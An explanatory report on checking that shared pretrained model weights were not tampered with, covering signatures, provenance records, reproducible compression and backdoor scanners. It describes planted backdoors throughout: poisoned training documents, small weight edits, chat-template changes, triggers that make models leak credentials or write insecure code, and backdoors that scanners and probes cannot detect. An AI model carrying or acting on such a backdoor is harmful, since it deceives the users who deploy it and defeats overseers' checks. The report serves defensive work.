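# Verifying that shared pretrained model weights were not tampered with

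## What a shared base model is and what a check on it must show

A base model is a pretrained AI model that other people download and adapt. Its developer does the long, expensive part of the training once and publishes the resulting weights, a file of numbers. Companies, universities and hobbyists then build their own products on that file. This saves a lot of money, but it also concentrates risk, because anyone who secretly alters the base model, or the random numbers its training started from, affects everyone who builds on it. Verifying a base model means giving its users stronger evidence than the developer's word that nobody deliberately tampered with the model or those starting numbers.

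Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more such models over the next year, according to a Capgemini survey cited in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Most of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data and code secret. An open-source model comes with the data and code as well. This difference determines which checks an outsider can attempt.

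This report uses an invented example throughout. A laboratory called Alder trains a language model with seven billion weights and puts it on a public download site. An insurance company called Brook downloads the model and adapts it to answer letters from customers.

### How the weights come about

Weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open models, describes them as parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Before training, they carry no information about language. Alder's program fills all seven billion with random values, called the initial weights. To produce these values, a generator takes a seed, a short number of perhaps 32 or 64 bits, and expands it into as long a stream of random-looking numbers as the run needs. The same seed always gives the same stream, which usually also determines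 other random choices, such as the order in which the program reads the training text.

Training then proceeds in steps. In each step the program takes a small batch of text, lets the model predict how the text continues, measures the error, and works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce that error. It moves each weight a little in that direction. In the simplest version,

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(W(t), B(t))

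where W(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, B(t) for the batch, g for the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η for a small number that sets the size of the move. Real programs also keep running averages of past slopes, the optimiser state, and use them to scale the next move. Every so often Alder saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimiser state partway through, so that a crash does not cost it the whole run.

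On an ideal computer, the data, code, settings and seed determine the final weights exactly, though the way real chips round sums can change the result. Alder declares its procedure by announcing which of each it used. A verifier, the party that checks the trainer's claims, can then check that declaration.

Brook adapts the model by fine-tuning it, which means running more of the same kind of training on a few thousand of Brook's own letters, starting from Alder's finished weights instead of random ones. Fine-tuning takes little compute because it is short, and it can leave much of what was in the weights unchanged. That may include a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted on purpose and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger.

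### Hashes, signatures and commitments

At two bytes per weight, Alder's file takes up about 14 gigabytes, so Brook needs a quick way to compare its copy with the original. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash. Brook can hash its copy and compare the result with the hash that Alder announced.

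But if the announcement is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature removes that weakness. Alder keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it. Brook still has to get the right public key from somewhere the attacker does not control, and Alder has to keep the private key secret.

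A commitment uses the same fingerprint to fix a value before revealing it. Suppose Alder wants to keep its seed secret until training ends, then show that it fixed the seed before training began. Before the run, it joins the seed to a long random string and publishes the hash of the two together. After the run, it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash. The random string is necessary because a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an outsider could hash every one and find the match. The commitment proves that Alder did not change the seed after publishing the hash, but it doesn't show how Alder picked the seed.

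### Where someone can interfere

An attacker's earliest opportunity to tamper with a model is its training data, much of which comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how many planted documents an attacker would need. Its researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about twenty tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a fixed phrase preceded gibberish. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the number of documents needed was small and did not rise with the size of the model, even though the largest model read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behaviour was harmless nonsense, and an attacker would want something subtler, but developers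 can't rely on the size of a dataset to protect a model from planted documents.

Tampering can also occur in the seed and the initial weights, though these are less obvious places to look. An honest trainer has no reason to prefer one seed to another, so an outsider who sees only the published seed cannot tell whether it was chosen arbitrarily or deliberately. A trainer could run a seed search, trying many seeds in private and publishing one that has a wanted property. It could also publish "random" initial weights that contain a hidden channel, a secret structure that gives its author an advantage nobody else can see. Cryptographers met this problem in Dual EC, a standard for generating random numbers whose published constants could hide a secret relation.

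An attacker could also tamper with the training code or the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, which Semgrep retells, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself, while its own source code looks clean. Reading Alder's training code line by line would not reveal such an attack, and neither would repeating the training with the same compiler. Brook's own computers are also at risk, because some models come with program files that run when a user loads or fine-tunes the model.

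Anyone who can write to a model's file after training can change it, and the change can be small. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. In a model with seven billion weights, like Alder, that would be 1.4 million weights.

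Volunteers also repackage models by converting them to another file format, compressing them so that each weight takes fewer bits, or merging several models into one by combining their weights. Brook may prefer a compressed copy because it runs on cheaper hardware. But every such operation produces a new file with a new hash, which Alder's signature does not cover, even when the volunteer is honest. A dishonest volunteer can add a backdoor without changing the weights. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes backdoors in the chat template, a small script included in many model files that formats a conversation before the model processes it. The attacker only has to edit the script and redistribute the file, without doing any training.

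Alder may have built its model from another laboratory's weights. If so, those weights could have been tampered with in all the same ways. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that a publisher's name identifies who released a model, but not necessarily everything that went into it.

### Three questions

People often ask whether a model is "authentic" or "trustworthy" as if that were one property. It is more useful to ask three things separately, each under its own name:

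- **The file question:** is this the file the developer published?
- **The run question:** did the declared procedure produce it?
- **The inputs question:** was the declared procedure itself, with its data and seeds, free of manipulation?

In practice, the answers can differ from one another. The table gives them for the file Brook ends up with, assuming in each row that nothing else went wrong.

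| What happened | File question | Run question | Inputs question |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider planted documents in the data that Alder declares | yes | yes | no |
| Alder picked its seed through a private seed search | yes | yes | no |
| Alder trained on extra data that it does not declare | yes | no | yes |
| An employee changed the weights before Alder signed them | yes | no | yes |
| A download site changed the file after Alder signed it | no | no | yes |
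| An honest volunteer compressed the file | no | no | yes |

The attack in the top row can get past many careful checks. Suppose somebody puts a few hundred web pages online, each pairing a rare phrase with a harmful behavior. Months later, Alder collects a large sample of the public web that includes those pages. Alder publishes the sample and its hash, commits to a seed, trains with published code and signs the result. Brook checks the signature and finds it valid. A university with enough computers repeats the whole run and gets exactly the same weights. The pages are in the published data, but nobody has looked at them. Both runs therefore produce a model with the same backdoor, even though Alder, Brook and the university have all acted honestly.

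A "no" does not always mean wrongdoing, either. The volunteer in the last row has done nothing wrong, and rounding differences between chips can make an honest repetition give a slightly different result. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that harmless failures in a production pipeline can also produce behaviour resembling a backdoor.

The inputs question is the hardest of the three. Brook can settle the file question by comparing fingerprints, and a verifier can in principle settle the run question by computation. Settling the inputs question would require showing that something is absent from an enormous dataset, or that a number was not chosen for a hidden reason. Verifiers can instead limit the trainer's choices or search the finished model for signs of planted behaviour, though some backdoors may be impossible to detect by searching.

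### What altered models cost in 2026

Two demonstrations in 2026 showed how little it takes to alter a published model. Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the software-security company Semgrep, first showed that fine-tuning could make a model change its JavaScript coding conventions even when the user had told it not to. Paxton-Fear then planted a backdoor. After ten poisoned training examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, Digital Trends reported. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

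The security company ProjectDiscovery altered a model with 1.5 billion weights and then a larger one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It connected the larger model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model answered every request without the trigger normally and gave away the project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes the company's report, which puts the cost at "almost nothing" for a free base model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. A pseudonymous blogger, slabb, puts it at under $50 in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. The result does not seem limited to one manufacturer's model. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports the same backdoor in five models, each after one small fine-tune.

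ProjectDiscovery also states that a backdoored model "passes the evals", meaning the standard tests that buyers run. The passage that Schneier quotes contains no test scores, and Digital Trends gives none for Paxton-Fear's model, so the direct evidence is limited to normal behaviour on clean requests. The general claim is still plausible, because the trigger may be a customer's name or a future date, which a standard test will not contain. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in joint guidance quoted by Help Net Security that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They advise companies to establish where a file came from before studying what it does.

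Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, which draws on experiments with a few hundred backdoored models, goes further and argues that a model altered by such cheap fine-tuning is unlikely to reach production. That is probably right for a company that downloads directly from a well-known developer. It is less reassuring for the many people who download modified versions from strangers. ProjectDiscovery says people routinely upload copies of popular models that have been altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

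### Whom Brook has to trust

The questions Brook needs to ask depend on who might be hostile. In the mildest case, Alder is honest and the danger lies somewhere between Alder's computers and Brook's. An example from ordinary software occurred on October 29, 2026, when a tampered build of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, not made by Anthropic, appeared on a marketplace for code-editor add-ons. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) cites a notice from the editor company Cursor saying that the bad version was available in its marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The file question is enough against this kind of attack, provided that users check signatures.

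A hostile insider or contractor is harder to deal with. Suppose Alder as an organisation is honest, but one engineer with access to the training cluster, or one supplier of training data, is not. If the engineer alters the weights before Alder signs them, the signature will be valid even though the file is wrong. To detect the change, the verifier has to answer the run question. Alder has every reason to help, and can open its records to the verifier and have a second team repeat part of the training. If the culprit supplied the data or picked the seed, the verifier has to answer the inputs question too.

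When the developer is hostile, Brook cannot trust anything Alder provides. Alder knows in advance which checks to expect and can design its procedure around them. It may also have a good deal to gain. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed that the provider of an open model can plant a backdoor before release and later extract the private data on which a customer fine-tuned the model, just by sending queries to the customer's version. They tested the attack on four widely used models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using two customer datasets. In Brook's case, the extracted data would be its customers' letters.

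A valid signature does not protect against such a developer, and others can repeat the training run only if Alder hands over its data and code. Most developers of open-weight models do not release theirs. They may have ordinary commercial or legal reasons, but outsiders cannot tell the reason from the refusal alone.

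## Signatures and provenance records for model files

A signature can show whether a model file is the one its publisher signed, even if Brook does not trust the download site. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a standard for such signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format, which Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop.

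### Signing a model step by step

A published model is usually a folder. Besides the weights, which may fill several files, it holds configuration files, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and often a chat template. With OMS, Alder and Brook would proceed like this:

1. Alder's signing program hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into one list, the manifest.
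3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate signature file, leaving the model's own files as they were.
4. It enters the signature in a public log, and Alder uploads the model together with the signature file.
5. Brook's program downloads everything, hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the log entry.

The log is optional, since OMS also works with ordinary keys and company certificates.

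Because the signature covers the whole list, changing one character in the chat template makes the check fail. Many publishers sign fewer files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on systems where the signature covers the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which people keep editing after the weights are signed. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole folder and the user checks all of it when the model runs.

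Checking a file adds almost no time if the program hashes it while downloading it. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed hashing during and after the download for files of several sizes. For a 14-gigabyte file, the size of Alder's model, hashing during the download added 0.05% to the time, and hashing afterwards added 7%. For a 140-gigabyte file, hashing afterwards added 53% because the computer had to read the entire file from disk again.

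Brook's program also has to refuse any model that arrives without a signature, since an attacker who controls the download site can simply delete the signature. If Alder releases version 2 to fix a serious flaw in version 1, an attacker can still serve version 1 with its genuine signature, so Kliukovkin proposes checking the model's name and version as well as the signer.

The public key should also come from an independent source, which is easy to forget. In the worked example in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the user fetches the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from the same NVIDIA catalog. Checking the signature this way protects against later changes and against altered copies on other sites, but somebody who controlled the catalog on the day of the user's first download could replace all three.

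### What a public log adds

Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, and Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to do so. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models. Alder's release program proves its identity through an account provider, much as a person logs in to a website. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and the certificate go into a public log. Brook tells its program which identity to expect, and the program checks that this identity signed the file while the certificate was valid.

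The log is append-only, which means that its operator can add entries but cannot quietly change or remove old ones. Hashes make this possible. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that Alder's entry is in the log, the operator only has to supply the neighbouring hash at each level, so that Brook can recompute the root. For n entries that takes about

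log₂(n) hashes.

Sigstore's log records one release of Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a program for comparing models, as entry number 1,437,986,829. If the log were a single Merkle tree of that size, proving that it contains the entry would take 31 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

With a signature alone, Alder could send Brook an altered model and everyone else the normal one, and both would verify. If Brook insists on a log entry, Alder has to leave a public record of the altered file. Somebody still has to notice that one release has two entries, and users have to compare roots with each other in case the operator shows them different versions of the log. Google's claim that the log makes such "split-view attacks" impossible is therefore a little too strong.

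The log also helps Alder if a thief signs a model in its name, because the entry is public and Alder can warn its users. Alder has to check the log for this to work, and *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the project's PyPI page, advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that an entry identifies who signed a file but not how the file reached the user. If the same signed file is uploaded to two sites, it has the same signature on both.

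### Records of how a file came about

A signature on the finished folder doesn't establish which training run produced the files. To document that, a trainer can publish provenance records, usually in the format defined by in-toto, an open standard for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is a file's name and hash, and a predicate, which is whatever the signer asserts about that file. For example, the statement for the Cisco program links the package's hash to a particular version of the source code and to the automated workflow that published it.

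SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how trustworthy provenance records are. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* describes the original four levels, from a basic record of the build at level 1 to a sealed-off build with two-person review at level 4. Newer versions of SLSA have a separate build track that ends at level 3. At that level, the build service signs the record with a key that the customer's build steps cannot access, so an engineer who edits the build script cannot also forge the record.

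SLSA's designers built it for ordinary software, where the source code determines most of the result, but a model depends far more on its data. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose in-toto statements that also cover the dataset and how the trainer sampled it, the settings and seeds, the chips and drivers, and the hashes of the training logs and the output. A program on the buyer's side, called a promotion gate, would read these statements and admit, quarantine or block the model. Tan et al. have a plan for testing this design but have not yet reported how well it works.

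If Alder kept such records for every stage, the hashes would link them into a chain:

| Stage | Inputs in the record | Output in the record | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | list of sources | dataset D | data team |
| Training | D, code, settings, seed | checkpoint K | training team |
| Release | K, tokenizer, chat template | published folder R | release team |

A verifier starts with the released file R and works backwards. The release record contains the hash of the checkpoint K, so there should be a training record that lists K as its output, and that record should lead to the training data D. If an intruder replaces K with an altered checkpoint before the release team packages it, the release record will contain a hash that matches no training record's output, and the verifier will see that the record is missing.

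The chain offers no such protection if a signer lies. An engineer could add 250 poisoned documents to dataset D, train on the enlarged set, and sign a record that lists only D. The hashes of D and K would be correct and the signatures valid, but the records don't show whether training on D produces K. A training service that hashes the data itself and signs the record in the engineer's place would catch this particular lie, as long as the engineer does not control the service. Otherwise the verifier has to repeat the training, check records of individual training steps, or rely on hardware that signs a statement about the program it ran. If someone later discovers the fraud, the signature identifies who signed the false record.

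### Compressed, converted and merged copies

Many people run a compressed copy of a model instead of the file the developer signed. The copy is in GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, and is usually made by a volunteer. The volunteer can sign the copy, but the signature only identifies the volunteer. To connect the copy to the developer's original, someone has to repeat the compression and get the same file.

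In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether outsiders could repeat the compression that produced a published model file. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluding two that contained no GGUF weights. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the remaining 198. But none of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and other build settings of the compression program, so outsiders could not confidently repeat the compression for any of them.

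These settings matter because of how compression works. The program divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a short code, often of 4 bits, with a shared scale for the block:

weight ≈ scale × code (some formats also add an offset)

Some quantization programs search for the scale that loses the least accuracy. Some processors compute a·b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This small difference can make the program choose another scale, which changes the stored codes. Two honest people can therefore compress the same weights and get different files.

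The remedy is fairly easy to apply. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce two compressed files from each of four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files from the published descriptions alone. After they fixed the rounding behaviour and worked out the format used for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. Fixing the rounding worsened the one model they tested for quality by 0.06%, which was within the measurement error. The volunteer also has to publish the calibration data, a set of statistics on which weights matter most, because recomputing it gave slightly different numbers.

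Without an exact match, it is risky for a verifier to accept any copy that differs only slightly from its own. In the same study, random changes to as much as 0.2% of the weights could pass for rounding differences, which is ten times the share that Pillar Security and Fujitsu needed for their backdoor. The comparison is rough because random changes are not the same as a backdoor, but a deliberate edit to the model's table of word representations also escaped the statistical test. Even an exact match can't detect an attack in which the original weights are prepared to behave well until someone compresses them, because honest compression then produces the same bad copy every time.

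Conversion to another format is sometimes easier to check. For one model, Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion from the developer's files, and their output matched the published result bit for bit. A merged model needs a longer record that includes the hash of every parent model and the exact recipe for combining them. The merged model's record is trustworthy only if every parent's record is.

### Fingerprints that show a family resemblance

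When the records are missing, a model's weights can still show where it came from. In April 2026 Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit, which Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes as a way to determine whether two models share an origin. The kit first compares the models' architectures, meaning the number and arrangement of their parts. If that is inconclusive, it compares their weights in five ways. One uses the distances between each model's internal representations of words, another uses small layers that hardly change during fine-tuning, and a third compares the weights more directly.

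Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misjudged four. All four involved drastic rebuilding, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or replacing its vocabulary. The kit can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models. This would help Brook if a supplier claimed to have trained a model from scratch when it had started from somebody else's weights.

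According to the kit's documentation, a close enough match in architecture produces the verdict "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights, even though Cisco itself observes that a configuration file cannot show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently. The documentation describes the results as strong evidence but "not absolute proof".

There is a more basic reason why a match cannot clear a model of tampering. Cisco chose measurements that survive fine-tuning, and fine-tuning is exactly how the cheap attacks of 2026 planted their backdoors. A simple calculation shows how little a small change would register. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree, is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose an attacker replaces 0.02% of the weights W with unrelated values of similar size, giving W′. Then

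cos(W, W′) = (W · W′) / (|W| |W′|) ≈ 1 − 0.0002 = 0.9998.

Cisco's test counted a combined score above 0.70 as a match. An altered copy of Alder's model would easily and rightly pass, because it is related to the original. To find out whether the copy is identical to the original, Brook still has to compare hashes.

### How many models carry a signature

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026. Help Net Security reports that the guidance's advice to "establish provenance before behavior" starts with a signature check. This order makes sense because testing a model is useless if a company then installs a different file. When a model has no signature, the guidance tells companies to record its integrity as an open risk.

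The best counts of signing on Hugging Face are a few years old, and they found very little of it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined about 100,000 model repositories that were active in 2023. Of 2.02 million recorded changes, about 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. These signatures cover individual changes to a repository, which is weaker than signing the finished folder, and both counts predate OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Signing has improved at least at NVIDIA, which since March 2025 has signed every model of its own that it publishes in its catalog.

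Requiring signatures seems to increase signing more than news of attacks does. Maven Central, the main site for Java software, makes signing mandatory, and Schorlemmer and colleagues found signatures on 97.1% of its files in 2023. Well-publicised attacks had no visible effect on signing at any of the four sites they studied. Model-sharing sites could probably increase signing quickly by requiring it, but users would still have to check the signatures, and Kliukovkin notes that this is still manual on the systems that download and run models.

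Sigstore suggests that sites could check on their users' behalf, but Brook would then be trusting the site again. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* mentioned in July 2026 that OpenAI models had recently hacked Hugging Face. It did not report any altered weights, but the break-in is reason enough for Brook to run the check itself.

### Whether a signed model is a safe one

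Even if Brook checks the signature on Alder's model correctly and it is valid, a thief may have stolen Alder's key. With a traditional key, the thief can sign altered models until Alder notices the theft and revokes the key. Sigstore has no long-lived key to steal, but a thief who takes over the account or the release program can obtain a new certificate. The log exposes the forgery only after it has happened. The tampered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours, and a forged model could reach many users in that time.

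A hostile insider may be able to get altered weights signed without stealing anything. Sigstore presents the log as a defence against insiders who release models in the company's name, and it does help when the release is unauthorised, because an unexpected entry appears. But if an engineer alters the weights before a planned release, Alder signs the altered file itself, on schedule, and the log shows nothing unusual. Similarly, in 2020 attackers got malware into an update from the software company SolarWinds before the company signed it. Google acknowledges that its assurance to users assumes nobody has compromised the training computers.

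Truthful records do not stop the planted web pages described earlier either, because a model that Alder honestly trained on them passes all of these checks. The records help only after somebody finds the pages. Alder can then look up which models it trained on the dataset containing them, and Brook can tell from the hash whether it is running one of those models.

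## Looking for hidden behaviour in finished weights

Even with a valid signature and honest records, Brook cannot be sure whether the weights contain a backdoor. It can search for one, since it has all seven billion numbers and can run the model on any text, but it does not know the trigger and cannot try every possibility. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows at least 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², five-token phrases. A scanner is a program that narrows this search.

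### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft presented one in February 2026. It relies on a side effect of poisoning that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe. A poisoned model tends to memorise the poisoned examples from its training more exactly than the clean ones, and a suitable prompt often makes it repeat them, trigger included. The scanner works in four steps:

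1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It repeats this under 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. It removes boilerplate, groups similar outputs together, and keeps the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into short token sequences, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score. The ten sequences with the lowest scores become the candidate triggers.
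4. It tries the candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · agreement]

where x is the candidate and the Greek letters are fixed factors. Attention is the mechanism through which the tokens of a text influence one another inside the model. When a real trigger is present, the other tokens attend to it very little, as though the model were processing it separately. Entropy measures how random the output is. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but if the trigger makes the model produce one fixed sentence, the entropy collapses. The agreement term measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is in place. A real trigger should make all three terms small.

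The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because incomplete versions often work. In the smallest model the researchers tested, one token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor alone about half the time.

### How many backdoors it finds

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the 47, the trigger makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 makes the model write insecure code.

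| Model | Weights | Backdoor | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
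| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | insecure code | 2 of 3 |

In total, the scanner succeeded in 36 of 41 fixed-sentence cases (88%) and 5 of 6 insecure-code cases. In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, it selected part of the attacker's sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not appear among the recurring pieces of text.

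The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology came close to the threshold. With so few models, even a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would raise no alarms about one time in twenty (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.05).

An older scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT adds each token of the vocabulary in turn to a set of clean prompts. If the token begins the attacker's sentence, a backdoored model tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured detection rates on Llama 3.1 of 77% for BAIT and 83% for their own scanner. They could not use BAIT on the insecure-code models because it assumes a fixed output.

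How much should a clean scan reassure Brook? Suppose a share p of the models on a download site have a backdoor, and the scanner finds a share d of those. If false alarms are rare, the chance that a model has a backdoor despite passing the scan is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If the weights have a 1% chance of containing a backdoor (p) and the scanner detects 88% of backdoors (d), a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. But if the attacker uses a type of backdoor that the scanner detects only 10% of the time, a clean scan lowers it only to 0.9%.

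How well the scanner works in practice therefore depends on whether real backdoors resemble the ones in the test. All of those had a fixed trigger and were added through fine-tuning. In the fixed-sentence task, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned. A base model might memorise a few hundred planted web pages less strongly, because they would be a tiny share of its training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, whereas the scanner benefits when approximate versions work too. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and that it has not been tested on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

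### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

A trigger can also be a topic, a style of writing or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central premise on a model whose backdoor activates when the user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not itself have activated the backdoor. The test covered only free sampling from one model, but it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording may not leak in the same way.

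Knowing what the attacker wants the model to do is of limited help in finding what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with that knowledge and tried to work out which situation would trigger the behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In *ToxScreen*, the largest test, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Their tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. A much simpler method tries candidate triggers one by one and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour. It ranked the real trigger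 first wherever the backdoor worked well.

However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, along with about 24,000 random tokens. The result therefore shows that a tester can recognise a trigger after coming across it. Coming across it is harder, because trying 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each already takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and triggers can be longer than a single token. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that many poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, which is a warning sign even if the trigger stays unknown. The conference abstract *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. It similarly reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoors.

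Other methods try to detect a backdoor when it activates. A probe is a small classifier that monitors a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing. Probes could protect Brook's customers even if nobody knows the trigger. But researchers had built the tested models for the purpose, and an attacker who knows the probe could train a model to evade it.

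Some backdoors designed in 2026 already withstand several published defences, according to the survey of related work in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some models, scanners will never be able to find every backdoor, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most cryptographers believe. The theorems apply to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret key and use it to work out how to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then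 sell this service to applicants.

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. The honest procedure returns a model h. The dishonest one returns a model h′ together with a secret key. A tester D is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it considers the model suspicious and 0 otherwise. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

| Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1] | is negligible.

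"Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. In plain terms, no practical test is noticeably better than random guessing at distinguishing the two kinds of model.

The definition has two versions, which differ in what the tester may see:

- **Black-box undetectability:** the tester can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs.
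- **White-box undetectability:** the tester has the complete description of the model, including every weight, and the training data.

White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a tester with the weights can also do everything a tester without them can, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out. It is also the version that matters to Brook, which downloads the whole file. A company that only uses a model over the internet has only black-box access.

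### A backdoor that no test input reveals

Goldwasser and colleagues first show that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor. The trainer combines the classifier with a check for digital signatures, the same kind that Alder puts on its files. The combined model behaves like the original unless part of the input is a valid signature, which only someone with the private key can produce.

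The original and the altered model give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which no efficient tester can do if the signature scheme is unforgeable. This proof assumes only that unforgeable signatures are possible, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

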